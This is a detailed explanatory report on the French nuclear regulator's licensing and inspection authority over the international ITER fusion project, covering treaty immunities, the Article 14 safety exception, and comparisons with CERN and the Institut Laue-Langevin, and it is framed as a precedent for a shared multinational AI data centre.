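# The French nuclear regulator's authority over ITER, and what it suggests about hosting a multinational AI site

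## ITER, its seven Members and the French nuclear licence

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France, next to the French atomic energy commission's Cadarache centre. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom (the nuclear energy community through which the European Union takes part) are the seven Members of the ITER Organization, the international body they set up to build it. France is the host state, and its law treats the reactor much like any other large nuclear plant. The ITER Organization needed a state licence to build the reactor, and it needs the agreement of France's nuclear safety regulator before it takes certain steps in construction and operation. One country's regulator rarely licenses a machine that rival powers own in common, so ITER is a useful precedent for anyone planning an AI data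 centre that several countries would share.

### The machine and its hazards

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a hot ionised gas, away from the walls. Its fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei fuse into helium and release a neutron when the plasma is hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius. According to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d’information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2025), the main goal is to sustain at least 500 MW of fusion power, ten times the heating power that goes into the plasma, for more than six minutes. ITER is meant to show that fusion works at this scale and to test equipment for later reactors that would generate electricity, which ITER itself will not do.

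The danger in a fusion reactor comes from its radioactive materials. The plasma cannot run away as a fission chain reaction can, and a total loss of electrical power stops it. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of 12.3 years. Because it is hydrogen, it soaks into solids, later escapes from them, and forms tritiated water, which people can absorb through the lungs or skin. Neutrons carry 14 of the 17.5 million electronvolts that each fusion reaction releases. Because they have no electric charge, they pass through the magnetic field and strike the surrounding structure, where they make metal, dust and cooling water radioactive, a process known as activation. In its annual review, the French regulator, ASNR (2025), lists the large quantities of tritium, the intense neutron flux and the activation of materials as serious matters for radiation protection, and expects them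 to make waste hard to manage during operation and decommissioning.

Safety at ITER therefore means confining hazardous material and protecting people from radiation. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion takes place, is also part of the first confinement barrier. An error in its dimensions or welds can therefore become a nuclear safety question long before any tritium reaches the site.

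### Who pays and who runs it

The Members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it entered into force on 25 October 2007. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six Members 9.1% each. They pay mostly in kind, through domestic agencies with their own staff and budgets, which order components from industry and deliver them to the ITER Organization. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) records that Europe makes five of the nine steel sectors of the vacuum vessel and South Korea makes four. The American agency supplies the modules of the central magnet, and the Chinese and Indian agencies have sent correction coils and parts of the cooling plant.

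Contributions in kind complicate responsibility for safety. The ITER Organization is the licensed nuclear operator, responsible to the French government and the regulator for the design, manufacture, construction and operation of the whole installation, but other governments' agencies hold the contracts for most of the hardware. When a supplier on another continent delivers a flawed part, the ITER Organization has to explain the flaw to the French regulator, even though it did not place the order.

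The Members govern the ITER Organization through the ITER Council, where each is represented. The Council appoints the Director-General, approves the budget and schedule, and reviews progress. The Director-General, currently Pietro Barabaschi, runs the organisation and represents it legally, including before the French authorities. At the Council's June 2026 meeting, described in the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), he reported on the project and the Members heard presentations on manufacturing, assembly and licensing. They also welcomed the regulator's agreement to exempt the vacuum vessel from the French rules implementing the European pressure equipment directive, which saves the project time and money. The Council has no vote on such decisions. In Article 14 of the Agreement, the Members undertook that the ITER Organization would observe the host state's laws on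 nuclear safety and licensing.

### How France licenses a nuclear installation

French law classes large nuclear facilities as basic nuclear installations (*installations nucléaires de base*, or INB), and ITER is INB no. 174. The government and the regulator share the licensing work, and their roles change as a project advances.

| Step | Who decides | ITER's case |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The operator files it with the government | First filed in January 2008, refiled in March 2010 |
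| Technical review and public inquiry | The regulator reviews; the state's local representative opens the inquiry; the results are advisory | 2010 to 2012 |
| Creation decree | The government, after an opinion from the regulator | Decree 2012-1248 of 9 November 2012 |
| Resolutions | The regulator | Resolution 2013-DC-0379 of 12 November 2013, since amended |
| Hold points | The regulator | Foundation slab, neutral-beam cell, tokamak assembly |
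| Commissioning authorisation | The regulator | Still to come |

#### Application and review

The ITER Organization replaced its first application with a new version on 25 March 2010 and updated it five times, the last in April 2011. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the file ran to 6,000 pages. Its main document was the preliminary safety report, which gave the first full statement of the safety case. A safety case is the operator's documented demonstration that the installation protects workers, the public and the environment. The report covers possible failures, such as a burst cooling pipe or a loss of vacuum in the vessel, and external threats such as earthquakes, floods and aircraft crashes. For each accident scenario, it describes the barriers that should prevent the event or limit its effects.

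The regulator, then the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), examined the file with help from a standing group of experts. In November 2011 the ITER Organization answered with a letter of numbered commitments, and in June 2012 ASN sent back a letter listing further demands. ASN later wrote much of the content of both letters into binding requirements, though neither letter was a licence condition when signed. Meanwhile, the public could comment in an inquiry from 15 June to 4 August 2011, and the commission that ran it gave a favourable opinion that September. The state's environmental authority, the local information commission, the prefect (the government's representative in the region) and the European Commission also gave opinions, but none of the bodies consulted could grant or block the licence.

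#### The creation decree

In the summer of 2012 the ITER Organization reported in its newsletter that ASN had sent it a draft of the decree and that it would send comments. The ecology ministry formally referred a draft to ASN on 23 October. A week later the commissioners who head ASN heard a representative of the local information commission and then the ITER Organization, and on 6 November they approved the text in ASN's *Avis n°2012-AV-0172* (2012). Prime Minister Jean-Marc Ayrault and the ecology minister, Delphine Batho, signed the decree on 9 November.

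The decree that Ayrault signed differs slightly from the draft that ASN approved. In the draft, the design, construction and operation of the installation "aim to limit" the consequences of certain accidents; in Journal officiel's *Décret no 2012-1248 du 9 novembre 2012* (2012) they limit them, which makes the operator's duty stricter. The draft also allowed ASN to withhold some later authorisations until it had a satisfactory file on the system that removes tritium from the air. The final version requires the operator to send that file before ASN grants those authorisations. These changes are small, but they show that at this step the regulator advises and the government settles the wording.

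The decree authorises the ITER Organization to create the installation and sets limits on it. The site may hold at most 4 kg of tritium, about 1 kg of it in the vacuum vessel. Fusion power may not exceed 700 MW, and the plasma current may not exceed 15 million amperes unless ASN agrees to more. The operator must limit the consequences of five named accidents, including a fire in the tritium building and an explosion of dust or hydrogen in the vacuum vessel, and must rule out four others, including the accidental irradiation of a person near the automated casks that carry radioactive parts out of the machine.

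Other articles give the operator twenty-five years from publication to commission the installation and require it to review the installation's safety every ten years. When the experiments end, the government will name another operator to dismantle the machine, and the ITER Organization will hand over the installation along with the fund set aside for the work. France will then be left with the radioactive remains of a machine that seven Members used, so it has its own reason to care how the others build it. ASN made a similar point in its 2012 opinion, calling it essential that the future dismantling operator take full part in the technical and financial choices from the design stage.

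The government keeps some role after signing the decree. If the tritium-removal system performs markedly worse than expected, the decree treats the shortfall as a notable modification of the installation, which requires a new authorisation under French law.

#### The resolution of 2013

ASN adopted its main resolution on ITER on 12 November 2013, a year after the decree. A resolution is a binding decision in which the regulator sets technical conditions for one installation. The public had three weeks to comment on the draft, and nobody did. ASN was still studying how ITER would withstand extreme events, a review it had ordered after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Construction was moving too fast to wait for the result, so ASN issued a first set of requirements at once. Four commissioners signed the resolution, which carries no minister's signature.

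The resolution adds requirements for individual components to the decree's limits for the whole installation. The consolidated text, ASN's *Décision no 2013-DC-0379* (2013), requires the vacuum vessel to withstand a plasma current of 17 million amperes, two million above the decree's limit, and an internal pressure of 200 kilopascals, about twice atmospheric pressure. The operator must design for up to a tonne of dust in the vessel and provide ways to estimate its mass and remove it. Other requirements cover fire, waste storage, ageing of the vessel steel, and the emergency system that shuts down the plasma.

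Much of the resolution is a timetable for submitting documents, and ASN has been flexible about the deadlines. The original version, ASN's *Décision n°2013-DC-0379* (2013), gave the operator until the end of 2014 to present the design and safety analysis of the equipment in three nuclear buildings. Amendments in 2015 and 2017 changed the deadline for two of the buildings to two years before the arrival on site of beryllium, a toxic metal then planned for the inner wall. The ITER Organization has since chosen tungsten instead, so that deadline may never take effect. ASN made both amendments itself, without a new decree.

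#### Hold points and commissioning

A hold point is a step that the operator may not begin until the regulator has agreed to it. The resolution sets three hold points for construction. One covered pouring the concrete slab that carries the tokamak. Before the pour, the operator had to show, among other things, that the supports were strong enough and that the surrounding building would stay leaktight in an accident. ASN agreed in July 2014 (ASN, 2014). The second concerns the cell for the neutral-beam injectors, which heat the plasma. The third, requirement 174-07, concerns the assembly of the tokamak itself, and ASN withheld its agreement under this requirement in January 2022.

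Before the first hydrogen plasma, which involves no tritium, the operator sends the regulator, ASN, a file on the planned operations and their risks, and may go ahead if ASN makes no comment within a year. ASN must explicitly agree to the next set of experiments, which use hydrogen and helium.

The decree defines ITER's commissioning as the first plasma of deuterium alone, when fusion reactions begin to produce neutrons in significant numbers. The regulator authorises commissioning, and may authorise partial commissioning earlier, for instance if the operator wants to receive tritium on site. The first plasma of deuterium and tritium needs a further authorisation, for which the operator must update the relevant parts of its original application. ITER could therefore be built and commissioned and still lack permission to run the experiments the Members are paying for.

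### The regulator

A French law of June 2006 on nuclear transparency and safety made ASN an independent administrative authority. Such a body is part of the state and publicly funded, but sits outside the ministries. Five commissioners lead ASN and make its main decisions collectively. The President of the Republic appoints three of them, including the chair, and the presidents of the National Assembly and the Senate appoint one each. Commissioners serve a single six-year term, so they have no reappointment to seek. The law forbids them to take instructions from the government or anyone else, including when they vote on a hold point.

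For most of ITER's history, a separate public body, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), studied operators' files and gave ASN an expert technical opinion, and ASN then decided. A law of May 2024 merged the two into the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) from 1 January 2025, so the body that assesses the ITER Organization's safety case now also rules on it. The government wanted quicker decisions as France prepared to build new power reactors. Many of IRSN's staff opposed the plan, arguing that experts outside the deciding body are freer to publish unwelcome findings, and the National Assembly voted down a first attempt in 2023. The merged authority kept the college of five and the ban on instructions, and its internal rules must set out how it separates expert assessment from decision-making.

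The split between government and regulator matters for any argument about host power. France's elected government made its one large decision on ITER in 2012, but the regulator's college, which the government may not instruct, makes the recurring decisions that can delay the project.

### Where construction stands

The tokamak's core consists of nine modules, each made up of one sector of the vacuum vessel, a thermal shield and two large magnet coils. On 25 and 26 November 2026 crews lowered the seventh into the assembly pit. It weighed about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear. It was the first that had to fit between two modules already in place, and at the tightest point it had 48 mm to spare on one side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two are due to be installed in the second quarter of 2027, according to *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*,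 a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (罗, 2026). Europe's final vessel sector had reached the site by early October, as World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported. Assembly is running about six months ahead of the schedule the project adopted in 2024.

That pace follows a long repair campaign. In 2022 the ITER Organization found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields. It also found that the edges of some vessel sectors were out of tolerance, which might have kept the automatic welding tools from working. Contractors finished removing about 11 km of pipe from the shields in July 2026. The last repaired sector went back to the assembly teams on 2 September, according to the ITER Organization's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026). Three sectors now rest on their permanent supports, and the teams have begun preparing to weld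 the ring together.

The regulator, ASNR, treats lowering modules into the pit separately from welding them into one vessel. It considers the assembly of the vessel still subject to requirement 174-07, and the ITER Organization planned to apply in 2026 for the authorisation this requires. The organization also planned to request changes to the 2013 resolution to fit the new schedule and a safety case that it would now build up in stages.

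The ITER Organization aims to begin research operation in 2034, reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and start deuterium-tritium operation in 2039, according to Nuclear News' *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility* (2026). The 2012 decree requires ITER to produce its first deuterium plasma within twenty-five years, by November 2037. The present plan places that plasma in the opening research phase, after the hydrogen plasmas. Research operation is therefore due to start less than four years before the legal deadline. If the project slips by more than that, the ITER Organization will have to ask the French government for more time.

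## How an international organisation came under French nuclear law

The ITER Organization holds a French nuclear licence, but much of French law does not bind it. Like other international organisations, it has immunities that limit the power of its host state's courts and officials over it. The seven Members wrote an exception for safety law into its founding treaty, and that exception gives the French regulator its authority over ITER.

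### What the immunities protect

Immunity from jurisdiction means that national courts may not hear a case against an organisation unless it agrees. Immunity from execution means that nobody may seize its property to enforce a judgment, even a valid one. Inviolability protects its premises and papers. Grammatico-Vidal, in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* (2009), describes inviolability as barring the host country's administrative and judicial agents from entering the premises without the organisation's consent. Six of ITER's Members granted all three protections in November 2006 when they signed its *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*. The United States did not sign, and grants immunities under its own statute.

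The Headquarters Agreement between France and the ITER Organization, which appears in the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008), repeats these protections for French territory. Its Article 4 allows few exceptions. The organisation can expressly waive its immunity in a particular case. A third party can sue over a road accident involving one of its vehicles, a winning party can enforce an arbitration award made under one of its contracts, and a creditor with a final court order can have money deducted from a staff member's salary. None of these exceptions covers a technical fault such as a defective weld.

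Article 4 also protects the organisation from requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any form of administrative constraint. This last protection matters most for a regulator, because public authorities ordinarily use administrative constraint to make an unwilling company comply. The organisation can waive it only case by case, and only in connection with road accidents and arbitration awards. On its own, Article 4 would leave very little that the French nuclear safety authority could enforce.

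States grant such protections because only the host of a shared organisation has police, courts and tax inspectors on the spot. Grammatico-Vidal gives the legal equality of the members as one of the grounds for ITER's immunities. She writes that without these immunities, the host country would enjoy a dominant position over the other members. She takes the point from a United Nations legal memorandum on taxation. A host that taxed a shared organisation would be collecting money the other members had paid in.

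Grammatico-Vidal was then head legal adviser at Agence ITER-France, the agency inside the French atomic energy commission (CEA) that handles much of France's part in the project, though she wrote in her own name. She worked for the host's side and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger that the host would dominate, so her account deserves some weight. In *Independence*, an explanation of its legal status, the ITER Organization similarly says that its immunities are there to prevent pressure or control by any Member or government.

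### The exception for safety law

Article 14 of the ITER Agreement, the founding treaty reproduced in the IAEA's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007), takes part of this protection away. Under it the ITER Organization must observe the host state's laws and regulations in these fields:

- health and safety, both for the public and for workers
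- nuclear safety
- protection against radiation
- licensing
- the handling of nuclear substances
- protection of the environment
- protection against malicious acts, such as theft and sabotage

France treats the list as exhaustive. In a paper for a UN workshop on nuclear power in space (*Atelier sur l’utilisation des sources d’énergie nucléaire dans l’espace*, 2012), it described the fields as strictly limited. The list leaves out tax law, contract law and most employment law. It also gives France no say over which experiments the Members run, unless an experiment raises a question of safety or another listed subject.

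Within those fields, however, the exception is broad and brings in French authorities besides the nuclear regulator. The French Defence Code counts deuterium and tritium as nuclear materials, and a senior defence and security official has inspectors who check how the ITER Organization guards and accounts for them. Labour inspectors oversee safety at work. Not every French official with a say over ITER is as independent as the nuclear regulator, because senior defence and security officials work within ministries.

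The exception also covers later changes to French law. Negotiators for the seven Members finished the text on 1 April 2006. On 13 June, France passed the nuclear transparency and safety act that now governs ITER, and the act applied because Article 14 has no cut-off date. The safety review that ASN ordered after the Fukushima accident also covered ITER, and France's United Nations paper cites this as a sign that ITER comes under the ordinary regime.

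France has to pay for changes to its own rules in one area, the dismantling of the machine. The ITER Organization will build up a fund for dismantling once the machine is operating, and the Annex to the Headquarters Agreement sets out who is responsible if the amount needed changes. The organisation bears the cost if the change results from the project's design or schedule, or from new international standards, and France bears it if the change results from new French law on dismantling and radioactive waste. The Annex has no matching rule for construction or operation. When French requirements make the machine more expensive or slower to build, the Members bear the cost through their contributions.

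#### Waiver and duty

Two paragraphs of Article 12 connect the immunities to this exception in very different ways. Article 12(3) requires the competent authority to waive an immunity when it considers that the immunity would impede the course of justice and could be waived without defeating its purpose. For the organisation and its staff, the ITER Council must also find that a waiver would not be contrary to the interests of the organisation and its Members. The Council decides such waivers unanimously, so any one Member can block them.

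Article 12(4) applies without a vote and provides that the immunities "shall not diminish or affect the duty" to comply with the laws covered by Article 14. That duty falls on the Director-General and the staff as well as on the organisation. Article 16 of the Headquarters Agreement repeats the rule for France. The Director-General has an ambassador's privileges in France but must still follow French radiation protection rules.

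Grammatico-Vidal puts more emphasis on waiver. She argues that an international organisation's immunities are absolute unless it expressly waives them, and that no domestic law can override them, so the treaty needed a waiver clause for French law to have effect. But the clause lets each of seven governments block a waiver, so it could hardly support routine regulation. Routine regulation rests more on the standing duty in Article 12(4), because that duty applies whether or not the Council ever votes.

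Article 12(4) and Article 16 preserve the duty to comply, but neither expressly removes Article 4's general protection from administrative constraint. France's power to impose protective measures, including suspension of operations in an emergency, comes from the Annex to the Headquarters Agreement. Because the Annex is an integral part of the agreement, the natural reading is that this specific power prevails over the general protection, although the drafters did not say so explicitly.

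#### Safeguards inside the Council

Other provisions stop the Members from using their own institutions to avoid host-state law. The Director-General is responsible for safety and for taking the measures needed to comply with the laws covered by Article 14. He and his staff may not take instructions from any government, but that ban applies "without prejudice to Article 14", so they cannot use it to ignore a French safety requirement.

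Council decisions on matters of host-state law under Article 14 also need the agreement of Euratom, the treaty's "Host Party". Without this requirement, the other six Members could together outvote Euratom under the draft voting rules described in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), for instance to put off an expensive safety change. During construction, Euratom has three votes and each other Member has one, and a decision needs six. During operation, the other six hold 14 of the 20 votes, and a decision needs 11.

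### Why France needed its own treaty

Euratom holds the safeguard in the Council because France is not a party to the ITER Agreement. Under Article 1, Euratom is the Host Party and France is the Host State. Euratom sits on the Council, pays the largest share, and is the only Member with no right to withdraw. France provides the land, the regulator and the law. If the French government disagreed with ITER Members about compliance, it would have to act in the Council through Euratom.

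This split caused a legal problem. Euratom had decided in November 2006 to apply the ITER treaties provisionally on European territory while the Members ratified them. As Grammatico-Vidal explains, it was unclear whether Euratom's signature alone could commit France on a subject like immunity, or bring the commitment into French law. French courts disregard immunities that have not properly entered French law, so someone with a claim against the ITER Organization might have persuaded a French judge to hear it.

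Article 12(7) of the ITER Agreement called for a headquarters agreement with the host state. Valérie Pécresse, the French research minister, and Kaname Ikeda, the organisation's first Director-General, signed it at Cadarache on 7 November 2007. Parliament authorised its approval in February 2008, and the agreement took effect on 9 April. Under Article 55 of the French Constitution, a properly ratified and published treaty ranks above ordinary statutes, so judges had a firm basis for recognising the immunities.

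The agreement caused little controversy in parliament. Pintat (2008), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, told fellow senators that its terms were conventional apart from a particular emphasis on security and safety. His committee asked about waste, jobs, the start of work and the role of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Senate had seen the ITER Agreement itself only as a draft European decision, so this was the French parliament's direct vote on the terms under which the organisation would operate in France.

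The other Members helped shape the terms of the Headquarters Agreement, although they did not sign it. Their negotiators had drafted the main provisions by the spring of 2006, and the ITER Agreement empowers the Council to approve agreements between the organisation and its host state. The Headquarters Agreement gave the organisation immunities that French courts would respect and set out how French authorities could supervise it despite those immunities. France later described the outcome as the product of negotiation and mutual concessions.

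The ITER Organization was already a French nuclear operator when the Headquarters Agreement took effect. Under French rules, an applicant acquires that status when it files for a creation licence, and the organisation had filed about ten weeks earlier, on 31 January 2008.

### Applying, binding and enforcing

The common statement that ITER "is subject to French law" covers three different claims, only one of which is true without qualification.

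**French law applies to the ITER site as it does anywhere else in France.** The immunities belong to the organisation and to certain people, and Grammatico-Vidal stresses that they do not create a special territory with different laws. The land is also French. CEA has leased it to the ITER Organization for thirty-two and a half years from July 2010, after which the site and its buildings return to CEA. Contractors' employees work under ordinary French law, as do people whom a Member's domestic agency sends to the site without formally seconding them to the organisation.

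French law binds the ITER Organization only in the fields that Article 14 lists and in the few other cases the treaties provide for. Elsewhere the organisation follows its founding treaty, its own regulations and general international law. For example, it levies its own tax on salaries, and neither it nor its staff owe compulsory French social security contributions on them. French law may govern a contract, but only because the organisation has agreed to that.

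**French authorities can enforce the law against the organisation only in the ways it has agreed to.** Article 14 was binding on safety at work from the beginning, but the detailed terms on which labour inspectors could enter came in an additional protocol, which the parties signed in January 2009. According to ITER, the French Parliament approved the protocol in April 2010. In 2012 France and the organisation were still negotiating the conditions under which police and gendarmes could intervene on the site. Nuclear inspectors, however, had access rules from the outset, in Article 3 of the Headquarters Agreement.

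France's United Nations paper calls the ITER Organization's position exceptional for an international organisation because it may have to answer to French authorities, in particular the nuclear regulator and the labour inspectorate. But it does not answer to them in the same way as a French company. If it disputes what France requires under the Headquarters Agreement, the last resort is arbitration. If it refused to pay a French fine, its immunity from execution would apparently prevent France from seizing its assets.

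The organisation's immunity limits licensing less than it limits other forms of enforcement. The regulator can withhold its agreement to the next stage of construction without entering a building, seizing property or going to court. The organisation has committed by treaty to observe French licensing law, and it would breach that commitment if it built without the regulator's agreement.

### Whether the Members could have avoided host licensing

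The official accounts differ on how much choice the Members had. The European Commission presented Article 14 as a consequence of French law. It said that ITER would be a basic nuclear installation, that this status affected safety and licensing, and that the organisation would "consequently" observe the host's rules. France told the UN that the partners had accepted an exception to the organisation's immunities in order to guarantee safety. Grammatico-Vidal infers from Article 14 that the Members wanted French nuclear safety regulations to govern the project. Signing a clause is weak evidence of wanting it, since a government may accept a term it does not want in order to reach agreement on the site. Comparable research facilities provide better evidence of which parts of the arrangement were open to choice.

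| Facility | Operator's legal form | Under nuclear-installation law? |
|---|---|---|
| ITER, France | International organisation | Yes |
| Tore Supra, France | French public research body | No, industrial environmental law |
| JET, United Kingdom | European joint enterprise | No, industrial environmental law |
| Institut Laue-Langevin, France | Non-commercial partnership | Yes |
| CERN, France and Switzerland | International organisation | No, its own rules, which the host states certify |

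#### Earlier fusion machines

ITER is a tokamak, as were Tore Supra and JET, but neither of those earlier machines came under nuclear-installation law. JET began work in England in 1983, and Tore Supra started up in 1988 at Cadarache, next to the land where ITER now stands. When the ITER Organization received its creation decree in 2012, it said in a statement carried by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory that ITER was the first fusion device to qualify as a nuclear installation.

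Grammatico-Vidal suggests two possible reasons why some fusion machines are not classed as nuclear installations. Countries define nuclear installations differently, and a machine may contain too little radioactive material to reach the threshold. Tore Supra and ITER are both in France, so differing national definitions cannot explain why they are treated differently. That leaves the quantity of radioactive material, such as the tritium that ITER's licence allows on site. The ITER Organization therefore came under the nuclear regulator because of its machine's size and fuel, not simply because it does fusion research.

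JET is a less straightforward comparison, because it used tritium in some experiments and was under British law. It shows that the classification depends partly on the country. The Members chose ITER's host country in 2005, deciding between Cadarache, which China and Russia supported, and Rokkasho in northern Japan, which the United States and South Korea supported. Article 14 refers only to "the Host State", so choosing Cadarache meant that French safety law would apply.

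After hard bargaining, Japan gave way on the site in return for a fifth of the organisation's posts, a share of Europe's industrial contracts, European support for its candidate as Director-General, and a joint research programme in Japan. None of these concessions limited the host's regulatory powers. Perhaps the Members thought that any host would insist on keeping these powers, or perhaps they did not expect them to matter as much as contracts and jobs.

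#### The Institut Laue-Langevin

The Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble uses a research reactor that France licenses as a basic nuclear installation. France and Germany set up the institute in 1967, and the United Kingdom joined in 1974. Research bodies from the three countries are its partners, and ten other European members took part when Grammatico-Vidal wrote. The institute is a non-commercial partnership without the status of an international organisation.

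Foreign ownership therefore did not take a reactor out of the French licensing system. If the ITER Members had chosen a similar legal form, they would still have needed a licence, and there would have been no comparable immunities for Article 14 to limit. The partners at Grenoble, however, were a few friendly European states. The United States, Russia and China were much less likely to put a shared machine into an entity fully subject to French courts and taxes. Choosing an international organisation protected them from the host in every field except those they listed. According to France's UN paper, ITER is the country's only basic nuclear installation with an operator of this kind.

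#### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the Franco-Swiss border, comes closest to showing that another arrangement was possible. Like the ITER Organization, it is an intergovernmental body with immunities, and it produces radiation and radioactive waste on French soil. The French act of 2006 includes particle accelerators in its definition of basic nuclear installations, and CERN operates the largest in the world, but France has not classified CERN as a basic nuclear installation. Instead, under an agreement of 2000, CERN promised that its largest accelerators would have guarantees equivalent to those of French nuclear safety law.

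France, Switzerland and CERN replaced that agreement and two older ones with a single text, signed in November 2010 and in force since September 2011. CERN (2010) told its governing council that different rules had applied on the French and Swiss parts of what was technically one facility. Under the new agreement, CERN writes its own safety rules and submits them to the French and Swiss authorities, who certify in writing that the rules give guarantees equivalent to those of national law (Conseil fédéral suisse, 2011). The authorities must consider CERN's operating needs and the protection of its interests when they do so.

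The parties meet at least twice a year. French and Swiss officials visit the site on dates and themes agreed with CERN, and make extra visits if needed. CERN must respond to the observations and requests they send. National law still applies directly to some matters. CERN needs permits to import or export radioactive material, and the host states dispose of its radioactive waste under their own rules. Both governments also keep the right to act in the interest of their security, which may include "requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". At ITER, France can order a suspension rather than request one.

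ASN represented France in the working group that drafted this agreement, so it was accepting a certifying role at CERN in the same year that the ITER Organization submitted its revised application for a full nuclear licence. A treaty can depart from an ordinary statute, so France could legally have used a lighter arrangement for ITER too, and in that sense the Members and France chose to have the host state license ITER.

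France might not have offered ITER the lighter arrangement that CERN has. CERN's machines straddle a border, so one country's licence could not sensibly have covered them, and CERN had operated under its own agreements with its hosts for decades. ITER stands entirely in France, will hold kilograms of tritium, and will leave France with a radioactive structure to dismantle. France therefore had much stronger reasons to insist on its ordinary nuclear law for ITER, and the other Members had less reason to expect an exemption.

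The two arrangements also differ in how a party can leave them. France, Switzerland or CERN can end the 2010 agreement with three years' notice. Article 14 lasts as long as the ITER Agreement, and changing it would require a unanimous recommendation from the Council and ratification by all seven Members.

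## Inspection of premises the host may not freely enter

The French regulator can refuse ITER permission to proceed without entering the site, but it needs to know what is happening there to judge whether it should. The ITER Organization's premises are inviolable, so inspectors do not have the right of entry they have at a French company's nuclear plant. France and the organisation addressed this in Article 3 of the Headquarters Agreement, under which the Director-General in effect consents in advance to a limited number of inspections.

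### How Article 3 works

Article 3, as published in the Journal officiel de la République française, restates the organisation's inviolability and sets out when French officials may still enter. The French authorities draw up periodic framework programmes of inspections in agreement with the Director-General. Each programme must reflect the project's current stage, and it sets a minimum and maximum number of inspections, counting announced and unannounced ones together. For nuclear safety, Article 3 itself sets the range at five to ten a year.

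The Director-General does not approve these visits one by one. Whether the inspectors need his consent depends on why they are coming.

| Reason for the visit | The Director-General's consent |
|---|---|
| Inspection within the agreed programme | Counts as already given |
| Inspection after the French authorities find an anomaly | Counts as already given, and continues until both sides agree that all corrective measures are complete |
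| Fire or a similar event that threatens public safety or calls for immediate action | Presumed |
| Any other visit | Needed beforehand, from him or his delegate |

The ceiling of ten covers only the programmed inspections, not those that follow an anomaly or that the Director-General requests. The French authorities decide whether there is an anomaly, a term the article does not define, and a building site of this size produces faults all the time. Both sides must then agree that the organisation has corrected the anomaly before the matter can be closed. A regulator with a serious reason for an eleventh visit could therefore probably make one. The ceiling mainly protects the organisation from constant routine visits. The floor of five prevents a reluctant Director-General from negotiating the programme down to nothing.

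Article 3 is less clear about documents. Inviolability covers them, but the advance consent mentions only access to buildings and premises. Inspectors nonetheless spend much of their time at ITER reading records. Other provisions support this practice. The organisation has a general duty to cooperate with the French authorities, and the Annex obliges it to file the periodic reports that French law requires and to declare safety incidents without delay. The Annex also allows French officials to take samples and run their own tests.

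Once the agreement had been in force for a year, the French authorities became able to propose a new range for the number of annual inspections, and they can do so whenever they prepare a new programme. There is no public sign that the range has changed. The ITER Organization reported five inspections by the nuclear regulator in 2024 and five in 2025. Five is the minimum under Article 3, so the maximum did not constrain the regulator in either year.

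According to ASNR's *Bilan du contrôle* (2026), the regulator inspected Framatome's nuclear fuel site at Romans-sur-Isère 15 times in 2025 and an industrial irradiator in Marseille twice. ITER does not yet hold any tritium, so five visits a year is not obviously too few. But ITER's ceiling on annual inspections is well below 15, and it could begin to matter once the machine contains radioactive fuel.

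### Terms for labour inspectors

The exchange of letters reproduced in the Sénat's *Protocole additionnel, sous forme d’échange de lettres, à l’Accord de siège* (2009) sets separate terms for labour inspectors. The inspectorate and the Director-General agree a programme of visits each year, as the protocol sets no range for the number of visits. Inspectors can also come after a particular event. Someone chosen by the Director-General accompanies them around the site.

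The inspectors may question anyone who works there. They may also see the records that French health and safety law requires, from a list they draw up with the Director-General. They give the Director-General their observations at the end of the visit and confirm them by letter. They work jointly, or in close coordination, with the radiation protection inspectors on radiation protection. They also have an advisory role, and the Director-General invites them to the organisation's health and safety meetings as experts.

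Either side can end the protocol with six months' notice. The Headquarters Agreement has no such clause and lasts as long as the ITER Agreement. If the organisation ended the protocol, its duties under Article 14 would remain, but the inspectors would have to rely on the more general terms of Article 3.

### One inspection, from visit to reply

On 24 November 2025 the ITER Organization told ASNR that it suspected a contractor of fraud in making supports for the installation. French rules class these supports as "elements important for protection", the equipment on which the safety case relies. The contractor had worked on at least two work packages, and the activities concerned had stopped during the investigation.

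ASNR's inspectors visited nine days later, on 3 December. They went down to the space between the two foundation slabs under the tokamak, where pads protect the building against earthquakes, and then to the assembly pit and the assembly hall. They asked about the suspected fraud and examined a sample of deviations, where work had departed from a specified requirement.

After each inspection the regulator sends the Director-General a *lettre de suite*, or follow-up letter. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 3 décembre 2025* (2025) is dated 23 December and contains seven numbered requests. By the day of the visit, early results seemed to confirm the fraud. The supports should have had a paint that workers can clean of radioactive contamination, and they did not meet that requirement. ASNR asked the organisation to:

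- send its deviation reports and its analysis of the causes, once complete
- describe how it had supervised the manufacture of the supports
- explain what the paint was meant to do
- report whether the contractor's other work had the same problem

The remaining requests concerned older problems. In 2018 the organisation had found that some of the earthquake pads were coming away from the upper slab, and it had measured the gaps every quarter since. The gaps were closing, but there was no reading for the summer of 2025, and ASNR asked whether the omission was itself a deviation. It also asked how the organisation kept track of faults that would take years to correct.

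ASNR's last request concerned the temporary column in the middle of the assembly pit, which helps hold the vacuum vessel sectors in place. When crews lowered the second sector in 2025, the column and the sectors moved unexpectedly. Extra bracing kept the movement within limits when crews lowered the third. ASNR asked the organisation to show how the earlier movements had affected the column's anchorage in the slab.

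ASNR gave none of the seven requests priority. The Director-General had two months to reply and had to set a date for each commitment he made. He also remained responsible for addressing all the inspectors' findings, including those that had not led to a request. The deputy head of ASNR's Marseille office, who signed the letter, told him that ASNR would publish it on its website, as French rules on public information require.

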